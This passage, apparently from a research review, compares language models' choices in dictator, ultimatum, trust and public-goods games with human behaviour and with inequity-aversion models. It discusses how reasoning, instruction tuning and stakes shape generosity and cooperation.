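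The model also has no money at stake, whereas a human dictator who gives away $28 is $28 poorer. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reused instructions from an experiment with people, so its prompts promise payment in cash and ask the model to respond as if it were human. Araujo and Uhlig left out this framing and did not tell the model whether to earn as much as possible or to be fair. An instruction to maximise earnings would mainly have tested whether the model follows instructions. But without one, a generous answer may only reflect what usually counts as a good reply to a question about sharing.

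How closely a model's choices match people's can depend on both the model and how researchers collect its answers. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested models on 121 two-player games in which each player either cooperates or defects, using games for which an earlier experiment had data from more than 500 people. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, only for the label of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. They then had it reason through each game in steps and used a second model to filter out answers that failed a logic check. With this procedure, its pattern across the games closely resembled the human one. It cooperated 40% of the time on average, compared with 48% for people. Under the same procedure, a Mistral model cooperated 72% of the time and a Qwen model 57%.

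### The first experiments

In 2023, Horton gave several GPT-3 models choices between different divisions of money. As Cera Palatsi and colleagues recount, the most capable model consistently chose the option with the largest total for the two players when it had no instructions about what to value. It also followed instructions to be selfish, to care about equality or to care about the total. To reproduce the choices of real people, Horton needed a mixed population in which 52% of the agents were selfish, 32% cared about the total and 15% were inequity-averse. Preferring the largest total is a social preference, but it differs from inequity aversion because it values the other player's gains even when that player is already ahead, and the Fehr-Schmidt formula has no term for it.

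Aher, Arriaga and Kalai tested responders in the ultimatum game in the same year. Much like people, an early GPT-3 model turned down offers below 10%, mostly accepted offers of half or more, and became gradually more likely to accept as offers rose between those levels.

Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with human players in a wider set of games. In most of them, its choices passed a test of whether they could have come from a person. The trust game was an exception because GPT-4 was more trusting and generous than people typically are. Many people send nothing, but GPT-4 consistently sent something. At this point, it was reasonable to describe advanced models as playing like people, only somewhat nicer, but experiments with more models have since made that description hard to defend.

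### Ultimatum offers from 8% to 68%

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human user, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. As responders, the models stated the lowest share they would accept. The first two columns of figures below average over all these conditions, and the last two cover proposers that played for themselves.

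| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Payoff forgone against an AI | Payoff forgone against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 8% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% | 28% | no estimate |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 96% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 11% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 47% | 77% |

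GPT-5 mini comes close to the selfish prediction, while two of the models give away well over half. Inequity aversion can't explain offers above half, because the proposer gives up some of their own payoff to end up with less than the other player. Araujo and Uhlig call these offers altruistic.

The larger Llama's average of 44% is misleading. It seems the most human-like of the six because it is close to the human 40%, but it combines two kinds of play that are both far from that figure. With $10 to divide and another AI as the opponent, the model gave away about 92% when it played for itself and advised a human user to offer only about 20%.

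Araujo and Uhlig also read the models' rationales for their offers. In many, the model treats rejection as the main danger and recommends a large offer to avoid it. In one case, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI model so that the AI would accept, although a much smaller offer would probably have been enough. Some rationales contain errors, such as calling the game zero-sum even though both players lose from a rejection. If we take the rationales at face value, some offers that look altruistic are poor attempts to earn money, but Araujo and Uhlig warn that the written reasons don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

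The forgone payoff measures how costly the offers are. Araujo and Uhlig first work out the most a proposer could have kept if it had known the responder's minimum. For human responders they assume a minimum of 25%, and for AI responders they use the average minimum that the same model stated in the responder's role. The forgone share is then

(highest feasible payoff − actual payoff) / highest feasible payoff,

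where the actual payoff is zero if the offer falls below the minimum. Against a person, a proposer can keep at most 75%. One that offers half keeps 50% and forgoes a third of what it could have had. One that offers 20% forgoes everything, because the calculation assumes that the person rejects.

The measure therefore does not distinguish excessive generosity from excessive greed. Araujo and Uhlig note that models generally forgo more against people, and they suspect that training has made the models too polite. That may be true of the Llama models, but GPT-5 mini offered people only about 18% on average when it played for itself, so most of its 60% loss must come from offers that were too low. Following the selfish prediction works well only against selfish responders. In the rough population that Fehr and Schmidt sketch, only 30% of responders would accept an offer of 18%, so a proposer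 who made it would earn about 25% of the money on average, compared with 60% for offering a third.

In some cases, models that advised a human user did even worse. When the other player was an AI, their users lost between 45% and 100% of the feasible payoff. The 32B DeepSeek model's user lost all of it because the model recommended offers of about 10%, less than the model itself demanded when it responded to a human proposer.

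### Is the offer strategic or generous?

A dictator faces no threat of rejection, so the difference between a player's ultimatum offers and the same player's dictator gifts shows how much of each offer is strategic. If a player gives 10% as a dictator and offers 40% as a proposer, the threat of rejection accounts for the extra 30 percentage points, and at most 10 points come from generosity.

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a player with a guilt weight β below 0.5 gives nothing as a dictator but may still offer a third as a proposer in the ultimatum game. With β above 0.5, the player gives half in both games. A player who makes equally low offers in both games either has overlooked the threat of rejection or expects the responder to accept anything.

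Polachek and colleagues made this comparison for ten models, with 150 runs per condition. They followed an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, where the stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. The next table shows average ultimatum offers for the original stakes.

| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more as proposer than as dictator? |
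|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People in India | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

The people offered only 19%, rather than the usual 40%, because Andersen and colleagues worded their instructions to encourage low offers. The instructions explain that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the smallest offer would earn the proposer the most. The models got the same explanation, but five of them still offered clearly more than the people did.

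Only half of the models made larger offers when the other player could reject them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, shows the clearest strategic behavior. As a dictator, it almost always gave nothing. As a proposer, it most often offered a single rupee but fairly often offered more, and in its chain of thought it considers how little it can offer without being rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 37% as a proposer and gave even more as a dictator, so there is no sign that the threat of rejection raised its offers. There were generous and stingy models both among those that offered more when they could be rejected and among those that did not, so the size of an offer is little evidence of its motive.

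Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models fail to grasp the strategic difference between the games, but the models may instead have been following their prompts. The instructions for both games recommend the smallest gift, but the ultimatum instructions include a longer argument for it and describe a responder who accepts anything. A model that accepted this description would have no reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, and the longer argument might even lower its offer. A comparison without the advice would show which explanation is right.

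Without that advice, models still rarely match human averages. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the dictator and ultimatum games with twelve small models that anyone can download. A model counted as a match only if its average was reliably within 5 percentage points of the human one. One model matched the average human offer of 40% in the ultimatum game, and none matched the average of 28% that humans gave in the dictator game.

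### What responders accept

A responder's minimum gives a direct estimate of the envy weight α. Since an inequity-averse responder rejects anything below α/(1 + 2α), a minimum share s implies

α = s / (1 − 2s).

The averages that Araujo and Uhlig report imply an α of practically zero for GPT-5 mini, between 0.1 and 0.25 for Gemma, the larger Llama and DeepSeek, 1.3 for the smaller Llama and about 7 for Mistral. But 1.3 does not describe how the smaller Llama actually behaved. It demanded at least half in most conditions but accepted small amounts when it played for itself against another AI. No finite α produces a minimum of half or more, so those demands look more like a rule about equal shares.

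A model's stated minimum may also differ from what it accepts in play. Bin Tareaf had his models respond to nine actual offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, with twenty games for each. He then changed the rules so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. Under this rule, a responder who cares only about money should reject everything below 40. An inequity-averse responder should also raise its minimum if the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, because rejecting is then worth 40(1 − β) to the responder, which is more than the original zero for any guilt weight β below 1.

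One of the twelve models, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold correctly. It was the only reasoning model in the group, and it rejected offers up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Two models raised their thresholds part of the way, and two lowered theirs, which neither selfishness nor the Fehr-Schmidt utility can explain. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, so it took 10 points when it could have had 40. Two other models rejected almost every offer in the ordinary game, including equal splits.

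Qwen3-32B behaved most strangely. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but when rejecting an offer earned it 40 points, it rejected offers of up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which were worth less than rejecting. The new threshold is close to the third of the money that people often demand, and Bin Tareaf regards it as a memorised result from human experiments. He argues that a threshold is evidence of a preference only if it moves with the incentive, and only the reasoning model's did. All twelve models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better.

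### Trustors, trustees and the last round

In the trust game, the trustee's choice is like a dictator's, while the trustor, like a proposer in the ultimatum game, may act out of kindness, strategic self-interest or both.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including trust games. The models included the 2026 releases Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores on its trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.03 for the small GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. In trust games, people send about half of what they have. In the ultimatum game, the Claude models offered between 40% and 50%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

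Most of Affonso's games last ten rounds, and both players can see all earlier rounds. A selfish trustee therefore has a reason to return money, since she may receive more in the next round. This makes a high return weaker evidence of kindness in a repeated game than in a single one. The most advanced models had only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, and their opponents were simple fixed programs. Affonso's main comparison uses the trust index, which measures willingness to trust but not how much the models return as trustees.

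*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures what 20 models expect trustees to do. Each model receives a few past interactions and makes a prediction, which then shapes the examples in the next step. For all 20 models, the predictions settled within about 20 steps at a value that reflects the model's own expectations more than the starting examples. These expectations also predicted how the models behaved in single trust decisions, so a trusting choice may rest partly on a belief about the other player, as it often does with people.

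Affonso's data on ten-round games also help separate strategy from kindness. These games include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the last round, the other player can no longer retaliate, so a player who cooperates only for strategic reasons should stop. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people.

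Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but also allows that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game. A third possibility is that it cooperates out of habit. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection. If it followed the same rule in the last round, the 57% would mostly reflect how many of its programmed opponents had just cooperated.

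### Do the stakes matter?

Under the Fehr-Schmidt utility, the stakes should not affect the share a proposer gives. Ten times as much money makes the payoff and both penalties ten times as large, so the best division stays the same. People deviate from this somewhat. Andersen and colleagues found that proposers offered a smaller share when the stakes rose.

Models differ in how their offers change with the sum at stake. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiments, each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the average offer by 5 points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for the larger Llama model and 13 for the smaller one. It raised Gemma's average offer by 6 points and had no effect on GPT-5 mini's.

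These averages again hide differences between pairings. In Araujo and Uhlig's fitted estimates, DeepSeek offered people about half at every stake. When it played for itself against another AI, its offer fell from about 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000, and this pairing accounts for nearly all of the decline in its average offer. When Gemma advised a user who faced an AI, its recommended offer rose from roughly nothing at $10 to more than 80% at $10,000. No plausible social preference would lead someone to give a machine thousands of dollars but refuse to give it a few.

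Polachek and colleagues found that offers declined steadily as the stakes rose in only one of their ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which offered very little to begin with. The other models' offers stayed roughly flat or moved up and down. In half of the conditions, they also told each model that it already had 493 rupees before the game. Prior wealth had no significant effect on people in the original experiment, but nine of the ten models offered less when told they had it. A fixed preference for equal payoffs from the game would not produce this drop, since prior wealth doesn't change those payoffs.

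All six of Araujo and Uhlig's models offered more on average than they would have required as responders, so the risk of rejection by a responder like themselves can't fully explain their offers. Five of the six also changed their offers significantly depending on whether the responder was a person or an AI. Four of these offered more to people, and Gemma offered more to AIs. A single α and β can't capture this difference either, because the formula includes the other player's payoff but not whether that player is a person or an AI.

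Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, while GPT-5.1 offered 45% in Polachek and colleagues', even though its instructions recommended the smallest offer. The full DeepSeek-R1 offered 4% under the same instructions, while its smaller versions offered 33% in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment and 20% in Bin Tareaf's. Both the models and the prompts differed between these experiments, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the differences in offers.

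## Do groups of language models contribute to public goods?

In a public-goods game, several agents decide at the same time, whereas a dictator or a proposer deals with one other player. A model that starts out generous may contribute less once others free-ride.

Piatti and colleagues ran an early test of group behaviour with GovSim (2024), a simulation in which language-model agents take from a shared resource that runs out if they take too much. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models consistently used the resource up despite good intentions. One of the main ways people keep cooperation going is by spending their own resources to reward or punish each other. GovSim's agents could not do this, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents the option in a game where agents give to a common fund instead of taking from one.

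### A choice between two groups

Their experiment follows one that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them, and plays the public-goods game described earlier with that group's members, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each agent then gets another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, members can spend these to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes 3 away. Agents in the group without sanctions keep their extra tokens.

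The agents can't talk to each other. They can see what everyone did in the last five rounds, but their labels change every round, so an agent can't build a reputation or take revenge on a particular rival.

The table gives averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how much reasoning o3-mini does before it answers. The free-riding column counts decisions to contribute 5 tokens or fewer.

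| Players | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | near 0% at the end | 93% at the end | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
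| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did, and none of the four models without built-in reasoning free-rode. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini gave less and less, left the group with sanctions and eventually contributed nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount of around 10 tokens. The other two switched between cooperating and defecting.

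Llama's average is similar to the human average, but people initially preferred the group without sanctions and switched as the game went on. Llama chose the group with sanctions in 99.6% of its decisions. Each run has only 105 of these decisions, so Llama must have chosen that group almost from the start, without first having to learn that cooperation fails in the other.

### Rewards and punishments

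People punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o never punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence or just favour positive interactions.

In this game, deterring free-riders takes far fewer tokens with punishment than with rewards. When all seven agents are in the same group, one that keeps its 20 tokens gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens. The other six can wipe out this gain by spending one punishment token each. To get the same effect from rewards, they would have to give each contributor more than 15 tokens that the free-rider doesn't get.

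But punishment is expensive when it fails to change behaviour. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment token destroys four, the one spent and the three removed. So the average payoff per round is

40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × average number of punishment tokens per agent.

Llama's contributions should have earned it 51.2 tokens per round, but it got 46.8. It rarely punished, but the cost was enough to leave it with less than GPT-4o, which contributed five tokens fewer and never punished. At high effort, o3-mini contributed enough to earn 47.5 tokens but ended up with 37.0, less than the 40 its agents would have earned if they had contributed nothing and not punished each other.

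Bin Tareaf found a similar problem in a plain public-goods game with four small models per group and no choice of institution. Allowing punishment raises contributions among people, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Most models paid to punish in nearly every run, and contributions fell most in those that spent the most on it. Two Qwen models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

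Models may punish for reasons other than envy. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) let models pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate, either with the model itself or with someone else. GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 games when it was the victim and in 98 of 100 when someone else was. This looks more like enforcing a rule than envy, since the Fehr-Schmidt utility doesn't count inequality between two other people.

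### Why do the models contribute?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the agents' written reasons into categories. The cooperative models gave a cooperative argument for 92% of their contributions, compared with 28% for o1-mini. But they also cited maximising their own payoff for 85% of their contributions, and moral considerations for only 1%. One Llama agent, for example, wrote that giving all 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own, and said it hoped others would reward it.

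The argument that contributing raises an agent's own earnings is wrong for a single round, because the agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Contributing in the hope of rewards may make sense in a group that rewards as freely as Llama's did. High contributions could therefore come from misreading the game or from a sensible plan to collect rewards, without any concern for the other agents.

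When all the others contribute fully, a guilt-averse agent does the same only if its guilt weight β is at least 1 − multiplier/7. This threshold is 0.83 at a multiplier of 1.2, 0.77 at 1.6 and 0.64 at 2.5, so raising the multiplier should make such agents contribute at least as much as before. Llama contributed about 94% of its endowment at all three multipliers, which fits either a β above 0.83 or a simple rule to give nearly everything. o1-mini contributed 20%, 27% and 7%, and no fixed guilt weight explains why it gave least at the highest multiplier. However, the two new multipliers had only one run each, so o1-mini's results may be largely noise. Rewording the game as a community project made o1-mini free-ride less often, though it still did so in 46% of its decisions.

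The models' contributions also follow a different trend from people's over the rounds. In Bin Tareaf's ten-round game, people start by contributing about half of their endowment and end at around 15%. Eight of the eleven models with complete results started close to the human level, and none finished close to it. Seven gave more at the end than at the beginning, three gave exactly the same amount and one gave less. As a check, Bin Tareaf ran a simple program that matches what others give, as many people do, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

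*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* also found that contributions didn't decay in Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't contribute less in a round they knew was the last. They seem to respond to the kind of game but not to which round they are in. Steady contributions from such models may reflect a failure to adjust as much as a lasting concern for the group.

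### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, rests on a weak comparison between reasoning models and other models, although the averages in the table seem to justify its title. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and none shares its weights with a model in the other category, so the two groups differ in size and training as well as in reasoning. The prompts also asked every agent to justify its decisions, so the other models did some reasoning too.

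In the only comparison within a single model, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. This is not good evidence that more reasoning increases contributions, because the high-effort setting had only one run, in which the agents mostly gave either a lot or almost nothing. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning itself reduces contributions.

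Li and Shirado tested the claim more directly with a one-shot game in which four players each give all or nothing and the total doubles. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once, but in only 33% when it had to work through fifteen steps first. The rate also fell by more than half when the model had to reconsider its first answer. The effect of the steps is large, but they were not neutral. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and in one trial with five steps, the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so a model that followed it would partly be obeying an instruction to be selfish.

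They also compared models with and without built-in reasoning, with 100 trials each. Contributions fell from 96 with GPT-4o to 20 with o1, from 100 to 2 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version, and from 23 to 0 with DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed by far the smallest drop, from 99 to 93, when its reasoning was switched on. This comparison deserves the most weight because both results come from the same model.

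Other evidence is just as mixed:

- Bin Tareaf told Qwen3-8B to reason step by step in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points.
- Affonso measured 28.5% cooperation in the same kind of game for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.5% for its thinking version.
- *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that cooperation can also collapse with reasoning switched off. In one of its social dilemmas, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw eighty.

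Reasoning can turn a cooperative model into a free-rider, but in some models it has little effect. One plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the selfish move, while the rest of its training determines whether it makes that move. Affonso's results fit this explanation, since a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation across 25 models than its reasoning ability did.

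A selfish model can also change how the others behave. Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. With two of each, cooperation began at about 58% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o gave less over time and o1 gave somewhat more, but o1 still earned more than its partners by free-riding on them. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. GPT-4o was vulnerable in much the same way as the guilt-averse learners, which a selfish newcomer could exploit.

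### What newer models do

All of these experiments on reasoning used models that are now old. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran theirs between January and March 2025, and developers have since replaced those models several times.

Affonso shows how much cooperation can change when a newer model replaces an older one. In the prisoner's dilemma, which is close to a two-player public-goods game, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o mini to 6% with GPT-5 mini and under 2% with GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4, from 2026, cooperated 48% of the time. The rate for Google's models rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 71.5%.

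Even a single model's cooperation rate depends on the experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time in Affonso's repeated games, but in 96 of 100 one-shot games in Li and Shirado's experiment.

### Frontier models at the river and in the orchard

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, the two grid games in which Hughes and colleagues trained inequity-averse learners. The eight models include Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. In the main experiment, five copies of the same model played together in episodes of five trials, each up to 400 steps long. Each model played three episodes of each game.

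The new versions hide some of the rules. In OpenCleanup, an agent has to combine two basic tools in the right order to make one that works on the waste, and there are about 58 million possible sets of recipes. In OpenHarvest, the value of an apple depends on its colour and ripeness, and agents learn how by eating apples. The hidden rules and the map stay the same for all five trials. Between trials, an agent keeps a record of its discoveries and a short list of lessons it writes for itself.

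The OpenSocialJax prompts describe the dilemma to the agents. The OpenCleanup prompt explains that cleaning helps everyone, and the OpenHarvest prompt explains that a patch eaten bare never grows back. But the prompts also define the agent's objective as its own score: "Only the apples YOU eat count for you." Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately set no goal. A model that free-rides in OpenSocialJax is pursuing the objective it was given, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do without one.

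In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 collected the most apples. Its score jumped after the first trial, once the agents knew some of the recipes, and stayed high. Several other models' scores peaked in the second trial and then declined.

To see who did the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners,

1 / Σ s_i²,

where s_i is agent i's share of the waste that the team cleared. If all five clean equally, the number is 5. If one agent does 60% of the work and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. The number fell over the five trials for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which took longer to learn the recipes.

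A falling number could mean that the agents divided up the work, so Guo and colleagues also measured how much waste the teams cleared. Claude and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning high and their scores did not fall, which suggests specialisation. Both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

The agents' notes show how this can happen. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without going near the river, and noted that this had worked. Another agent in the same team cleared 49 squares and ate nothing. Agents see only their own scores, so those that harvested may have credited their success to harvesting and missed how much it depended on the cleaners.

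In OpenHarvest, no team kept its orchard alive for a whole trial. The table shows average points per agent, how many points each apple was worth, and how many apples the agents picked at the most valuable stage.

| Model | Points per agent | Points per apple | Picked at best stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 46% |
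| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 35% |

Dividing the points by the value per apple gives about 16 apples for each Claude agent and about 14 for each agent running another model. Claude's lead over most of the other models therefore came more from picking apples at the right time than from having more apples to pick.

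After the first trial, one Claude agent resolved never to take the last three apples in a patch, and the orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back wouldn't benefit them because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would take the apples.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard died as quickly as it did with the other models.

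Claude may have cleaned out of self-interest. In another experiment, the researchers told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a single cooperator among defectors earned more than a defector did when nobody cooperated, because apples don't grow unless someone cleans. If the same is true for Claude, cleaning may have been its best option once the others had stopped. To show that Claude made a sacrifice, we would need to know what it would have earned in the same team if it had stopped cleaning too.

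### Beside the learners of 2018

The language models cleaned too little and harvested too much, as did the ordinary reinforcement learners that Hughes and colleagues trained without a social reward. Claude, however, kept its river clean without any fairness term, which the ordinary learners failed to do. In the orchard in 2018, one envious learner among five used fines to teach the others to leave apples unpicked, but even Claude could not do this.

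A team with few cleaners can still succeed if the river stays clean and the cleaners get enough to eat. In the successful guilt-averse teams in Cleanup, two agents did most of the cleaning, so the effective number of cleaners would have been close to two.

The scores don't show which approach works better, because nobody has run inequity-averse learners in OpenSocialJax, and its games differ from the originals in other ways besides their hidden rules. The beam in the original Harvest took 50 points from its target. In OpenHarvest, it takes no points and only sends the target away for at least 12 steps, so it deters much less. One Claude agent noted that hitting a rival once or twice had not stopped the rival.

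The two kinds of agent also learn differently. The 2018 learners adjusted their networks over many training episodes, using a reward that included the fairness penalties. The language models had fixed weights and only five trials and their notes to learn from, but they could read most of the rules in advance.

An inequity-averse learner also observes a running total of every agent's rewards, while a language model in OpenSocialJax is never shown another agent's score. It observes only which agents eat and clean within its own view, so even a model with a strong aversion to inequality would often lack the information to identify who was ahead.

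## Where does a language model's generosity come from?

Unlike an inequity-averse learner, a language model shares as a by-product of training that had other aims. Its generosity could come from the human text used in pretraining, from the instruction and preference tuning that follows, or from the further training that produces reasoning models. This last stage often rewards correct answers to maths problems.

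Each possible source of generosity would leave different evidence. If generosity comes from human text, a base model (a model after pretraining and before any tuning) should already share. But it could have learned this from descriptions of people sharing or from textbooks and papers that report how much people give in the dictator game. A model that has only memorised the published results should make mistakes when experimenters change the rules so that the familiar answer no longer fits. If generosity comes from tuning, the tuned version of a model should give more than its base version in the same game. Any effect of reasoning training should likewise appear as a difference between versions of one model saved before and after that training. Comparing models from different companies can't separate these sources, because the models differ in text, size and tuning.

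### Early evidence for tuning

Some evidence suggests that it comes from instruction tuning. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models short stories structured like economic games. In the dictator stories, the model chose between an equal split, one that favoured the recipient and one that favoured the giver. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger and later ones leaned more towards equal splits and cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-3 models without instruction tuning showed no such trend with size. Chan and colleagues concluded that tuning played a crucial role, but also suggested that larger models may absorb more of the fair dealing described in their training text.

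The largest tuned models differed in version as well as size, so the trend mixes the effect of scale with changes in how OpenAI tuned them. Some of the stories also encouraged generosity. In one, Charles is rich and wants to help Jeremy, an old friend in financial trouble, by sharing his wealth. A model that recommends an even split may just be continuing the story sensibly.

Larger tuned models were also more likely to recommend rejecting a stingy offer. In this version of the ultimatum game, the proposer kept their share after a rejection, so rejecting made the responder poorer and widened the gap between the two players. Inequity aversion can't explain that choice, which looks more like a learned idea of how to respond to an insult.

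### Base and tuned versions of one model

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages of training, namely the base model, after instruction tuning, and after one further stage. That last stage is preference tuning for six of the families and reinforcement learning on maths for the seventh, the mathematics model DeepSeekMath.

In their public-goods game, three or five copies of one model play together for 200 rounds. Each round, every copy keeps its unit or contributes it, and each contributed unit returns between 0.4 and 0.8 units to every player. The table shows how often the copies contributed when they could see the last forty rounds, averaged over the four return rates tested.

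| Model family | Base | After instruction tuning | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 (built on Llama 3.1) | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Zephyr (built on Mistral) | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade (built on Qwen3) | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |

With tuning, contributions fell steeply in three model families, rose in three and stayed low in OLMo 3. The average contribution fell from 58% for the base models to about 37% at the last stage. The tuned models also cooperated less than the base models on average in five other games, including a trust game. If tuning were the main source of generosity, most of these numbers should have risen.

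But the base models' high contribution rates are weak evidence that pretraining makes models generous. Five of the seven base models contributed almost equally often whether a unit returned 0.4 or 0.8 to each player. For the three that always contributed, a guilt weight β above 0.6 would produce the same result. A simpler explanation is that a base model continues whatever text it receives, and after forty rounds of contributions the most likely continuation is another contribution. The Mistral base model contributed about 48% of the time at every return, which looks random.

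After instruction tuning, the Llama-based family contributed 51% of the time when a unit returned 0.8 and 26% when it returned 0.4, while its base model contributed 98% of the time regardless of the return. Tuning may therefore have changed the models partly by making them respond more to payoffs.

Repeated play can also magnify small differences, because each copy reacts to the others' past moves. When Liu and colleagues let the models see forty past rounds instead of two, average cooperation across six games fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after instruction tuning and 11 points after the last training stage. So part of the gap between base and tuned models comes from how they respond to a long record, and is weak evidence of how generous they are at the start.

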